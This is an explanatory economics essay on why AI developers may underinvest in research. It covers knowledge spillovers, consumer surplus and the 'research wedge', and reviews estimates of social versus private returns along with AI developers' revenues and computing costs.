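# Research externalities in AI development and their effect on economic growth

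## Why might AI developers invest too little in research?

An externality is a gain or loss to people other than those who choose and pay for an activity. Research has large externalities because a discovery in one laboratory can raise output in firms that paid nothing for it. Economists worked out the theory around 1960 with metals, medicines and aircraft in mind, but it also applies to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These developers pay for experiments and training runs, including failed ones, and earn revenue from the resulting models. Users, competing developers and later researchers also benefit, often without paying. A company that compares only its own revenue and costs may therefore turn down research whose total benefits to society would exceed its costs.

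The size of this effect matters for forecasts of economic growth. Many economists expect growth to speed up as AI takes over more of the work that people now do, and when this happens depends on how much developers spend on improving their systems. Some forecasting models assume that developers spend as much as they should. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses all investment to maximise the welfare of the whole population. In practice, each firm and household pursues its own interest. The result is called the market equilibrium, and the economics of research explains why it can differ from the planner's choice.

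### Why an idea differs from a chip

If someone finds a way to train the same AI model on half as many chips, a thousand companies can use that method at once without leaving less of it for each other. Economists call such a method non-rival, unlike a chip, which can't do another company's work while it is busy with one company's training run. In *Innovation*, a survey of the field, Bryan and Williams (2021) repeat Thomas Jefferson's comparison of ideas to a flame: once somebody has lit the first candle, it can light others without losing its own flame.

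Ideas are hard to price because the expensive part is discovering them. Society gets the most from a product when its price equals the cost of supplying one more unit, which for knowledge is close to zero. But at a price of zero, no private laboratory would recover what it spent on the discovery. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes this obstacle as especially strong in "big science", which requires very large investments in equipment. Frontier AI has come to resemble big science in this respect. Zhang, Zhang and Xu's *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that a single training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

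Every answer from a finished model uses chips and electricity, and the developer can charge for it. But others can copy the knowledge behind the model, such as the design of the network or the procedure for training it, almost for free.

### The arguments of Nelson and Arrow

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson examined why private firms spend less on basic science than society would want. He saw research as a continuum from applied to basic. In applied research, a firm has a narrow goal and can roughly predict what success will earn. If it can also charge for the full value of the result, the profit motive leads to about the right amount of research. In basic research, a firm can neither predict its earnings nor charge for the full value of the result. Nelson gave the example of Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak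 strain of cholera. They fell ill and recovered, then stayed healthy when he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. Pasteur dropped his original plan and investigated why. A poultry business could not have budgeted for that result and could have used only a small part of it.

Nelson therefore predicted that firms with many different products would pay for basic research, because an unexpected finding is more likely to be useful for one of them. Long delays before any revenue and a dislike of risk discourage other firms. He also saw that a firm that pays for basic research has a reason to keep the findings secret, and secrecy stops others from building on them.

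Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, extended the case from basic science to invention in general. He treated invention as the production of information and gave three reasons why a market economy would produce too little of it, two of which concern risk and pricing. Insurers can't sensibly cover the failure of a research project, because a researcher who gets paid either way has less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect remedy. Pricing is a problem because a discovery costs the same whether one firm uses it or all of them do.

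Arrow's remaining reason, that an inventor can own information only in part, has had the most influence on later work. A buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Anyone who does buy it can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Using the information in a product reveals some of it, and employees take more of it with them when they change jobs. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagined a laboratory that discovers that some metal resists high heat. A patent might let it charge firms that use the metal. But an inventor who then tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, as is everyone who benefits from what those tests find. No workable law could trace all of these uses and charge for them. Research used mainly as an input to other research is therefore the least likely to be profitable.

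When ownership does let inventors charge for information, the price turns away people who could have used it at no expense to anyone. The more effectively an inventor can charge, the less society uses the invention. Patents and secrecy therefore encourage more research but reduce the use of its results.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) looked back on both papers and stood by most of what he had written, with two relevant corrections. He had assumed that nobody could patent a scientific finding, but courts had since allowed patents on purified proteins and isolated genes. Such patents reward the discoverer but also let the holder shut out other researchers, so Nelson doubted that they speed up progress. He had also come to think that "market failure" doesn't adequately explain why universities and public laboratories exist, since these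 institutions have their own history and ways of working. This second correction weakens the theory as a description of science as a whole more than it weakens the narrower claim about what a profit-seeking company will choose to fund.

### Two ways that value escapes the developer

AI developers may invest too little in research because they capture only part of the value it creates. Users may pay less than the product is worth to them, and other developers may use the research without paying.

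Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Suppose that three firms would pay up to 100, 60 and 20 for an AI coding assistant, that the developer must set a single price, and that running costs are negligible. The developer earns the most by charging 60, which brings in 120 from two customers. The firm that would have paid 100 keeps a surplus of 40. The third firm does not buy, so the value of 20 it would have received is lost to everybody. Even without competitors, the developer collects only two thirds of the 180 that the assistant could be worth to the three firms.

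Arrow showed that this loss tends to be worse for major inventions. His argument was algebraic, but an example with invented numbers illustrates it. Buyers take 100 − *p* units of a good at price *p*, and a competitive industry makes the good for 60 a unit and sells it at that price. An outside inventor finds a way to make it for 40 and can charge producers a royalty of 20 a unit. The price stays at 60, sales stay at 40 units, and the royalties come to 800. Free use of the method would have cut the price to 40 and been worth 1,000 to society, so the inventor receives 80 per cent of the potential benefit. If the invention is instead drastic and cuts the cost to 10, the most profitable royalty is 45, which lowers the price to 55. The inventor then collects 2,025 out of a potential 3,250, or 62 per cent, and buyers get the price cut for free. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased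 against major inventions.

In the same example, a company that already dominates its market has a weaker motive to invent. A monopolist with costs of 60 would charge 80 and earn 400. If it cut its costs to 40, it would charge 70 and earn 900. The invention would add only 500, compared with 800 for the outsider, because 400 of the new profit replaces profit the monopolist was already earning.

A knowledge spillover occurs when people use research they did not pay for. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, distinguish copying by today's competitors from the help that a discovery gives to later research. Their examples of copying include the AI algorithms of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, which other people could learn and apply far from where they began. They cite smartphones as an example of help to later research, because smartphones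 led to millions of applications that the phones' makers did not write. Spillovers to later research can also be harmful. If researchers find the easy ideas first, each discovery leaves harder ones for those who follow. Jones and Summers regard it as an open question whether the help or the hindrance is larger.

In practice the two routes interact. When rivals copy an advance, they compete on price, and some of the developer's lost profit goes to users as consumer surplus. The routes still need separate treatment because eliminating one would not eliminate the other. A developer with no competitors would still leave surplus with its users, as in the coding assistant example. Even if it could charge each user exactly what the product was worth to them, it would receive nothing when another laboratory adopted its training method.

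Developers may also invest too little in research on making AI systems safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that this research produces mostly intangible results, with early costs and benefits that spread to others, and infers that there is probably too little exploratory safety work. The inference rests on the general theory, without any measurement of safety research.

### From lost value to lost research

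A developer may still do research when it captures only part of the value. To see when it would not, one can compare the private return, which is what an investment yields to the firm that makes it, with the social return, which is what it yields to everyone, including that firm. The captured share is the fraction of the social value that the developer receives. Economists call the ability to capture this value appropriability.

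Suppose five research projects cost 10 each and are worth 60, 40, 25, 15 and 8 to society. A social planner would fund the first four, spending 40 to get results worth 140, for a net gain of 100. The fifth costs more than it is worth. A developer that keeps half of the value would receive 30, 20, 12.5, 7.5 and 4, so it would fund only the first three, and society would lose the net gain of 5 from the fourth. A developer that keeps a tenth would receive at most 6 from any project, so it would fund none of them, and society would lose the entire net gain of 100.

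| Captured share | Projects funded | Research spending | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 3 | 30 | 95 |
| 30% | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the share of a project's value that the developer captures, from 100 to 50 per cent, cuts research spending by a quarter and reduces society's gain by a twentieth. Halving the share twice more does far more harm, because a developer gives up the projects that are barely worth doing first and the best ones last. The loss therefore depends on the projects close to the line between acceptance and rejection. If all the projects had been worth between 12 and 18, a developer capturing half the value would have funded none of them.

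The research wedge, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the social value of one more unit of research divided by its private value. A developer that keeps half the value of its next project faces a wedge of 2, and one that keeps a tenth faces a wedge of 10. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) uses the term for the gap between the social and private marginal returns, rather than their ratio. GATE has a setting with the same name and symbol, meant to represent the divergence between its planner and a real market.

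Suppose research spending can vary continuously, and let *V*(*R*) be the social value of spending *R*. The planner spends until the last unit of money brings one unit of value, so that *V*′(*R*) = 1. A developer that captures a share *s* of the value stops when *s* × *V*′(*R*) = 1, so its last unit of spending is worth 1/*s* = ξ to society. How much less the developer spends depends on both *s* and how quickly *V*′ falls as *R* grows. If value rises with the square root of spending, a developer that captures half the value spends a quarter of the planner's amount, and society still obtains three quarters of the possible net gain. In the example of five projects, a developer with the same share spent three quarters of the planner's amount.

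This also means that a high average return is weak evidence about the return on the next project. When the captured share is one half, the three funded projects return 125 on a cost of 30, more than four to one, while the unfunded project would return only 15 on a cost of 10. Jones and Summers draw the same distinction. Their method measures the average return to all research, but a decision to fund more depends on the marginal return, which they need further assumptions to estimate.

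### Why firms do so much research anyway

*R&D is a huge externality so why do markets do so much* (Tabarrok, 2023) gives figures of $463 billion a year for private research and development (R&D) and $138 billion for public, although the theory alone would predict little private research. Tabarrok's explanation is that company owners care more about the distant future than politicians do, because anyone who sells a company is paid for its prospects, whereas officials have usually left office before research produces results. Some readers doubted the figures, because companies report a good deal of ordinary software engineering as R&D. Another objection is that a small fraction of an enormous value can easily exceed the cost of producing it. In the table above, the project worth 60 goes ahead as long as the developer keeps a sixth of that value.

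Firms can also raise the share of their research's value that they keep. The simplest way is to sell at a good price before competitors copy the invention, but in AI that period is short. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between models, and found that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks. By their estimates, the ability that a developer carries over into its next models loses value more slowly, by roughly 40 to 50 per cent in a year. A company may therefore have good reason to pay for research even when each product loses sales quickly.

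Secrecy prolongs a developer's lead, because the developer can sell access to a model over the internet without disclosing how it trained the model, although departing staff know the method. Patents give a legal right to charge for an invention, but Bryan and Williams point out that no patent is strong enough to cover ideas the invention merely inspired. Finally, a developer can earn money on a complementary product, which customers buy along with the idea or because of it. A company that rents out computing power gains when better models increase demand for its machines, even if competitors also know how to build the models. This is a modern form of Nelson's point about firms with many products. Earning money this way also avoids some of the harm that Arrow saw in ownership, because the company can profit without keeping the knowledge from anyone.

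*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 2000) combines four distortions in one growth model: the surplus that innovators fail to capture, knowledge spillovers, business stealing (which the paper calls creative destruction) and duplicated work. Business stealing is profit that an innovator takes from rivals, which is a private gain but not a social one. Duplicated work occurs when several teams pay to find the same thing. Both can push research spending above the level a planner would choose. Whether they outweigh the other two distortions is an empirical question, and Bryan and Williams report that most studies find social returns well above private ones even after allowing for races and business stealing.

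## How much of the value of research do firms usually capture?

Economists began measuring the benefits of research in the 1950s by studying individual inventions. In 1958 Zvi Griliches compared the cost of developing hybrid corn with the value of the extra harvests, and found about $7 of benefit for each dollar of research. Later studies of 37 industrial innovations found a median social return of 71 per cent a year. Jones and Summers warn that such studies may overstate the typical return, because economists seldom write up failed projects.

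More recent work uses data on hundreds of firms or on a whole economy. The best-known results appear to differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In one, innovators capture about 2 per cent of the gains. In another, society earns between two and five times what the firm earns, and in a third, every dollar spent brings more than $13 of benefit.

### Which figure a growth model needs

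In the earlier example of five research projects, a developer that kept half of the value funded three. Those three cost 30 and created 125 in value, an average social return of about 4.2 to one, but the marginal social return, on the next project in line, was only 1.5 to one. The developer received 62.5, so its profit was 32.5, or 26 per cent of the value it created.

The research wedge, which none of these figures measures, is 2 because the developer keeps half of the value. Mistaking the share of profits for the captured share would put the wedge at nearly 4, and using the average return would put it above 4.

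A growth model needs the gap between the social and private returns on additional research, so a useful measurement gives both. The model has to predict how much a developer will spend, which depends on what a further project would earn. An average return shows only whether past research was worth its cost, and a share of profits shows only how firms and their customers divided the gains.

### Nordhaus and the 2 per cent figure

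William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), studied Schumpeterian profits, which are the profits firms earn from innovating, above a normal return on their capital. In his model, a new method lowers the cost of making something. At first the innovator keeps part of the saving by holding its price up. As competitors catch up, the price falls and customers receive the rest.

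Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept much of the value they created, profits should have risen strongly when productivity did. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and that this extra profit shrank by about 20 per cent a year. Over the whole life of an innovation, by his estimate, they kept 2.2 per cent.

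Innovators capture a smaller share of an innovation's total value than of its first-year value, because their extra profit fades while society keeps benefiting. Suppose an innovation saves society 100 a year forever, and the innovator gets 7 in the first year and a fifth less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, the innovator's receipts are worth about 24 today, or about 2 per cent of the 1,111 that the entire saving is worth.

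Nordhaus's estimate that firms capture 0.022 of the gains from innovation is an unreliable guide to their incentives to do research. Dividing 1 by it therefore gives an unreliable ratio of social to private value, 45. He counted all productivity growth as the gain from innovation, including what came from universities, government laboratories and workers' growing experience. No company paid for those advances, so we can learn little about a company's incentives from their value. He also used total profits, in which one firm's gain from taking a rival's customers cancels against the rival's loss, but a firm deciding whether to do research counts only its own gain.

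Research costs also complicate the 2 per cent figure, because the American national accounts of the time treated research as a running expense, which firms deduct before profit. A company that earned just enough to cover its research costs would show no extra profit, even if it had captured a large part of the value. The figure is good evidence that most of the benefit of technical progress goes to customers, but it doesn't measure how much a firm expects to keep from its next project.

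### Separating spillovers from business stealing

When one firm does more research, another may gain by learning from it or lose customers to it. A study that measures only the overall effect on other firms combines these two effects. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) distinguished them by separately measuring how close each pair of firms was in technology and in product markets.

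The measure of closeness in technology uses patents, which the American patent office sorts into several hundred classes. Suppose that half of firm A's patents are in chip design and half in software, while all of firm B's are in software. Their closeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the correlation between these two patterns, which is 0.71. If firm B has a research stock of $100 million, it adds $71 million to the pool of knowledge that firm A can learn from. The pool of rival research is calculated the same way, using each firm's sales by industry instead of its patents. A chip designer and a phone maker might be close in technology but sell to different customers, and such pairs make it possible to separate the effects of learning from those of rivalry.

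An outside event, such as a surge in demand for their products, might also lead firms to do more research and become more productive at the same time. To account for this, the economists used changes in state and federal tax credits, which alter the cost of research regardless of demand. Using data on 705 listed American firms from the early 1980s to 2001, they estimated a social return of 55 per cent a year, about 2.7 times the private return of 20.7 per cent.

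Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. At the median firm in their sample, each dollar of research stock goes with $2.345 of annual sales. A 1 per cent rise in a firm's own research stock raises its output by 0.015 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in the pool of related research raises it by 0.231 per cent. If all firms are alike, an extra dollar of research therefore adds this much output each year across the economy:

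2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 0.577, or 57.7 cents.

The firm that spends the dollar doesn't receive its neighbours' gain, but it does take business from rivals. A 1 per cent rise in rival research lowers a firm's market value by 0.086 per cent. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this reflects lost output and half lower prices, so the private return is:

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 0.136, or 13.6 cents.

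The wedge is then 4.2. It is larger than in the earlier study because the estimated private return is lower, while the social return has hardly changed.

About three quarters of this private return comes from business stealing, so the wedge depends heavily on the assumption that half the fall in market value is lost output. If all of the fall were lost output, the private return would be 23.7 per cent and the wedge 2.4; if none of it were, they would be 3.5 per cent and 16.

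Lucking and colleagues also estimated that, economy-wide, the social return fell from 64 per cent in 1985 to 61 per cent in 2015, while the private return rose from 15 to 18 per cent. The gap persisted after the arrival of the internet and very large technology companies, and there is some sign that spillovers were larger between 1995 and 2004.

Both studies measure the private and social returns on additional research, so they come closest to what a growth model needs. But their social return counts only the output of listed American firms, which leaves out gains to foreign companies and most start-ups. It is also based on sales, so it misses most of the consumer surplus. That omission could matter a great deal for AI, because many people use free or cheap AI products.

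The returns are also gross, meaning they do not account for knowledge going out of date. Suppose that a firm's research loses 15 per cent of its private value each year and that the discount rate is 5 per cent. The 20.7 cents a year in the 2013 study is then worth $1.04 today, so the firm roughly breaks even on its last dollar of research, as theory predicts. If knowledge goes out of date equally fast for society, the social value is $2.75. But a method that no longer gives its inventor an advantage may still be useful to everyone, and Griliches argued that society's stock of knowledge might not lose value at all. In that case the social value is $11 and the wedge is more than 10. These figures are rough, because a different rate of ageing would also change the estimated returns.

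### Dividing economic growth by research spending

Jones and Summers avoid the need to trace who learns from whom. They ask what would happen if a country stopped all research for one year and then resumed exactly where it had left off. It would save a year's research budget. Every later improvement would arrive a year late, so in each future year people would be poorer by one year's productivity growth. The benefit per dollar of research is

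*ρ* = (*g*/*r*) / (*x*/*y*),

where *g* is annual growth in income per person, *r* is the discount rate and *x*/*y* is research spending as a share of national income. For the United States they use growth of 1.8 per cent, a discount rate of 5 per cent and research spending of 2.7 per cent. Being 1.8 per cent richer for ever is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36 per cent of one year's income. Dividing 0.36 by 0.027 gives 13.3, so a dollar of research yields $13.30 of benefits on average. The same inputs give an internal rate of return of 67 per cent a year.

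The method includes failures and duplicated projects because it counts all spending. It also excludes business stealing, because sales that move from one firm to another leave national income unchanged. Its weakness is that it attributes all the growth to research and assumes that the benefits begin at once. Jones and Summers therefore test how much the result changes when they relax these assumptions one at a time.

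| Change to the baseline | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 |
| Discount rate of 7 per cent | $9.5 |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Half of growth needs no investment | $6.7 |
| Add net private investment to the cost | $5.3 |
| Add all investment that raises capital per worker | $4.0 |
| Official figures understate growth by 0.65 points a year | $18.1 |

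They consider 6.5 years a mid-range estimate of the delay. New products usually reach the market within a few years, but basic research can take 20 years to affect industry.

The treatment of capital makes the biggest difference to the estimate. A better microprocessor design is useless until somebody builds the chip, so progress also requires spending on new equipment. American capital is worth about 3.5 years of output. Keeping it in step with growth of 1.8 per cent a year therefore costs 6.3 per cent of national income, and adding research brings the total to 9 per cent. The resulting $4 is the return on research and equipment together, so it isn't directly comparable with the return on research alone.

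Some growth may also happen without investment, as it apparently did at a Swedish ironworks in Horndal, where workers became more productive for years. If half of all growth were like this, the baseline would fall to $6.70 and the return on the package of research and equipment to $2. After weighing these corrections, Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative average. They think allowing for better health or overstated inflation could raise it to $10 or even $20.

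The 2.2 per cent figure can't be the share that firms receive before paying for their research, because at $13.30 of benefit per dollar, they would get back only 29 cents for each dollar they spent. To break even, they would have to receive at least 7.5 per cent of the value on average, or 20 per cent if the benefit were only $5 per dollar.

### From the average return to the next dollar

To estimate the return on additional research, Jones and Summers assume that the growth rate of technology is proportional to *R*^*λ* × *A*^−*φ*, where *R* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology already reached. The crowding exponent, *λ*, is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when research effort rises by 1 per cent. It is below 1 if additional researchers partly repeat each other's work. The fishing-out exponent, *φ*, measures how strongly past progress slows further progress, which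 happens if people find the easy ideas first.

Nobody knows either exponent well, but past growth ties them together. In the long run, technology in this model grows at *λ*/*φ* times the growth rate of research effort. With growth of 1.8 per cent and a research workforce growing at 2 per cent, *λ*/*φ* must be 0.9. The marginal return is then the average return multiplied by

*λ* / [1 + (*λ* + *φ* − 1) × *g*/*r*].

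If *φ* is 1 and *λ* is 0.9, this factor is 0.9/1.324, or 0.68, and the baseline of $13.30 becomes $9 for the next dollar.

| Fishing-out exponent *φ* | Crowding exponent *λ* | Benefit of one more dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 1.58 | $11.4 |
| 1 | 0.90 | $9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | $6.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | $3.7 |

The top row holds only if doubling research effort more than doubles the rate of progress. If duplication keeps *λ* at 1 or below, the benefit is at most about $9.50. In the bottom row, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 17 per cent, but the next dollar still returns $3.70.

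Jones and Summers give another reason to expect a high return on additional research. A firm ranks projects by what it will earn from them. If those earnings have little to do with how much a project benefits others, the projects the firm narrowly rejects will benefit others about as much as the ones it accepts. Firms are also poor at ranking projects. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted which would succeed. If investors can't tell good projects from bad ones, the next project they fund should be nearly as good as the average one. The example of five projects instead assumed that the developer always knew which project was best.

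This method doesn't estimate a private return, so calculating a wedge from it requires assuming that companies keep spending on research until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. The wedge is then the social benefit of that last dollar. The baseline implies a wedge between 3.7 and 9.5, and the conservative average of $5 implies one between 1.4 and 3.6. Epoch AI's wedge of 10 in GATE is just above the higher range, though correcting for overstated inflation would put it within that range. All of these figures cover public and private research together, and private research alone may have a lower social return.

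### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on government research supports that suspicion. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) uses the budget histories of five American funding agencies to identify changes in research funding unrelated to the business cycle, then tracks productivity after those changes. Non-defence research returned between 140 and 210 per cent a year, far above the 55 per cent that Bloom and colleagues found for private research. Defence research had no measurable effect on productivity within 15 years. The non-defence return is probably high partly because governments fund more basic research, as Nelson's argument would suggest. Public agencies don't seek a profit, so the result can't be used to estimate the wedge between social and private returns for companies.

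Fieldhouse and Mertens describe a 2022 study by Myers and Lanahan, which found that small companies with research grants from the US Department of Energy captured between 25 and 50 per cent of the value their work created. If they would keep the same share of the value of their next project, the wedge, or the ratio of total value to the value the company captures, is between 2 and 4. However, the study used patents as a stand-in for value, and patents are a poor guide to what users gain.

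Most of these estimates count only benefits within the United States. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) tracked productivity in 69 other economies from 1980 to 2019. They calculate that the worldwide return on American public non-defence research is about twice the domestic return. Much of the foreign gain went to countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. If private research spread abroad as easily, the wedge of 2.7 from the 2013 study would roughly double. It probably spreads less easily, because public research is usually published openly, while companies keep many of their results secret.

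Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) gives a range of £5 to £20 of social value per pound of research. This matches Jones and Summers's range for dollars, so it is probably not a separate measurement. Specialists have not settled how large the return is. The *Pop-Up Journal*, a project of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, was set up to narrow the range, and its organisers note that the answer may depend on the context.

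There is good evidence that the share of research value firms capture varies between them. Bloom and colleagues found lower social returns at smaller firms, which tend to work in technological niches where few others can use their results. The economist Lehr includes this kind of difference in a growth model, where some firms create a lot of private value but add little to productivity growth. An AI developer's ratio of social to private returns could therefore be well above or below the 2.7 to 4.2 estimated for listed American firms, depending on how much its users pay and how quickly its rivals learn.

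## How much of AI's value do its developers keep?

The wedge of 2.7 to 4.2 estimated for listed American firms leaves out most of the consumer surplus, which may be a large part of AI's value. AI developers also pay much of their revenue to suppliers of chips and computing power, some of which make very high profits.

### What people would accept to go without AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users of AI tools whether they would give up all such tools for one month for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The study used answers from 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

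A yes or no doesn't reveal what the tools are worth to any one person. But fewer people refuse as the offer rises, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the share who refuse each sum. The median valuation is the sum that half of users would refuse. The mean is the area under the curve up to the highest offer:

mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ *S*(*p*) d*p*,

where *S*(*p*) is the share of users who would refuse *p* dollars.

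The result already measures consumer surplus, so there is no need to subtract the price of the tools. As Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains, people who give up a product also stop paying for it. Someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant worth $50 a month to them should therefore accept $30 to give it up for a month.

In March 2026 the mean valuation was $124.50 a month and the median was $11.40. Multiplying the mean by 115 million adult users and by 12 months gives $172 billion a year for the United States. In the July 2025 survey, the mean was $98, the median was about $3 and the total was $116 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $19 billion from additional users, and the rest from the combined effect of the two. In a third survey, in July 2026, the total was $183 billion. The mean valuation had fallen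 slightly since March, so the increase since then came entirely from growth in the number of users.

### How far a few high answers set the total

The mean is eleven times the median because a minority of users put a very high value on AI. In March 2026, 12 per cent refused $500. The method treats each of them as accepting exactly $500, so they contribute 0.12 × $500 = $60 to the mean, or almost half of it. The table shows roughly how the total changes with their true valuation.

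| What the 12 per cent would really accept | Mean per month | US total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $76.50 | $106 billion |
| $500 (the method's assumption) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $184.50 | $255 billion |

If every user had the median valuation, the total would be only $16 billion.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider their total conservative, because some people would want more than $500, and because losing AI for a year might be more than twelve times as bad as losing it for a month. But the question was hypothetical, and people may refuse an imaginary $500 more readily than a real one. People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a developer can only charge what they would pay. The total is therefore better evidence that the surplus is large than of its exact size.

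### Why paying users are hard to keep

Payment records avoid the problem of hypothetical answers, but they cover only people who pay. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used credit and debit card data on 174 million American consumers to track payments to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In April 2026, only 2.9 per cent of consumers paid for a product from at least one of the four. Nearly all of these customers had a basic plan costing $30 a month or less.

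This also casts some doubt on the surveys. A quarter of the users in the March 2026 survey had a paid subscription. If those users were typical, about 14 per cent of all adults would have one, five times the share in the card data. Employers pay for some of those subscriptions, and the card data leave out other providers. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the survey attracted unusually keen users. Frequent users value AI much more than occasional ones, so having too many of them in the survey would raise the estimated surplus.

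Depending on the provider, between 20 and 45 per cent of paying subscribers keep their subscription for a year, a lower share than for many other subscription products. Subscribers also switch providers more often around the release of major new models.

Egan and colleagues then built a model of demand to find out how much power each provider has over its price. A person who subscribes to both ChatGPT and Claude might simply like AI, or might find that each makes the other more useful. In the first case the two products compete, while in the second a cheaper ChatGPT would help sell Claude. Tracking the same people's purchases over time can distinguish these cases. The economists found that people differ widely in how much they like AI in general but have only weak preferences for a particular provider. Consumers are very sensitive to price and increasingly treat the services as substitutes.

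Both findings limit the share of AI's value that developers keep. Under a standard pricing rule, a seller's most profitable margin, as a fraction of the price, is one divided by the percentage of sales it loses when it raises the price by 1 per cent. Suppose an assistant costs $10 a month to run. If a 1 per cent price rise loses the developer 2 per cent of sales, the best price is $20 and the margin is $10. If it loses 5 per cent, the best price is $12.50 and the margin is $2.50. For a user who values the assistant at $50 a month, the developer's share of the $40 left after running costs is 25 per cent in the first case and about 6 per cent in the second.

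A developer keeps less of the value it creates when users can switch to a rival. Suppose an assistant is worth $50 to a user and costs $10 to run, so it creates $40 of value after running costs. A rival assistant is worth $47 to the same user and is priced at $12, which would leave the user a surplus of $35. The first developer can then charge at most $15, the rival's price plus the $3 difference in value, so it earns at most $5 of the $40.

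Egan and colleagues conclude that users will keep a large share of the surplus unless one provider reaches a quality that others can't match. Their data exclude free use and purchases by businesses, and businesses are a major source of revenue. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20 per cent of Anthropic's.

### What developers earn and spend

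Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, is the most detailed public account of a developer's finances. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the totals for the first half of each year, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the split for the second quarter of 2026.

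| Anthropic, $ billion | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | −2.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 |

The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), $72.4 billion of the loss is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, so that part has little to do with what the business earns.

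Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic's computing costs fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. These costs cover running models for customers and developing new ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic earns a gross margin of 85 per cent on running its models, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. If that margin applies to the second quarter, serving customers took about 15 of the 48 cents. Most of the other 33 cents, or nearly $4 billion in the quarter, probably went on training and experiments.

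OpenAI's accounts for 2025 were leaked. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Research accounted for $19.18 billion of those costs, according to 字母榜's *AI红利究竟被谁吃了？* (2026), an article on who profits from AI. OpenAI spent almost one and a half times its revenue on research. Even without its research costs, it would have lost about $1.7 billion.

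OpenAI's investors are funding research because they expect much larger profits later, so the company's current profits are a poor measure of the private return that guides its decisions. A company with a large research budget can still underinvest in research.

### What goes to chip makers and cloud firms

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing. Much of what AI developers spend on computing ends up with a few suppliers. In one quarter of 2026 the chip designer Nvidia made a net profit of $59.7 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion, about five times Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter. The memory-chip maker SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80 per cent in the third quarter.

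Cloud companies, which buy the chips and rent out computing power, are in a weaker financial position. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, but Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more cash than it brought in over twelve months, largely because it was building data centres. CoreWeave, a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips, lost $626 million in the second quarter after paying $640 million in net interest.

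In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that this division of profits will last. They point to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips. AI chips made up 9 per cent of the output of one of its leading production processes in 2025, and are forecast to make up 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have reserved capacity for years ahead, and a newcomer could not quickly get the same terms. AI developers have no similar hold over their customers.

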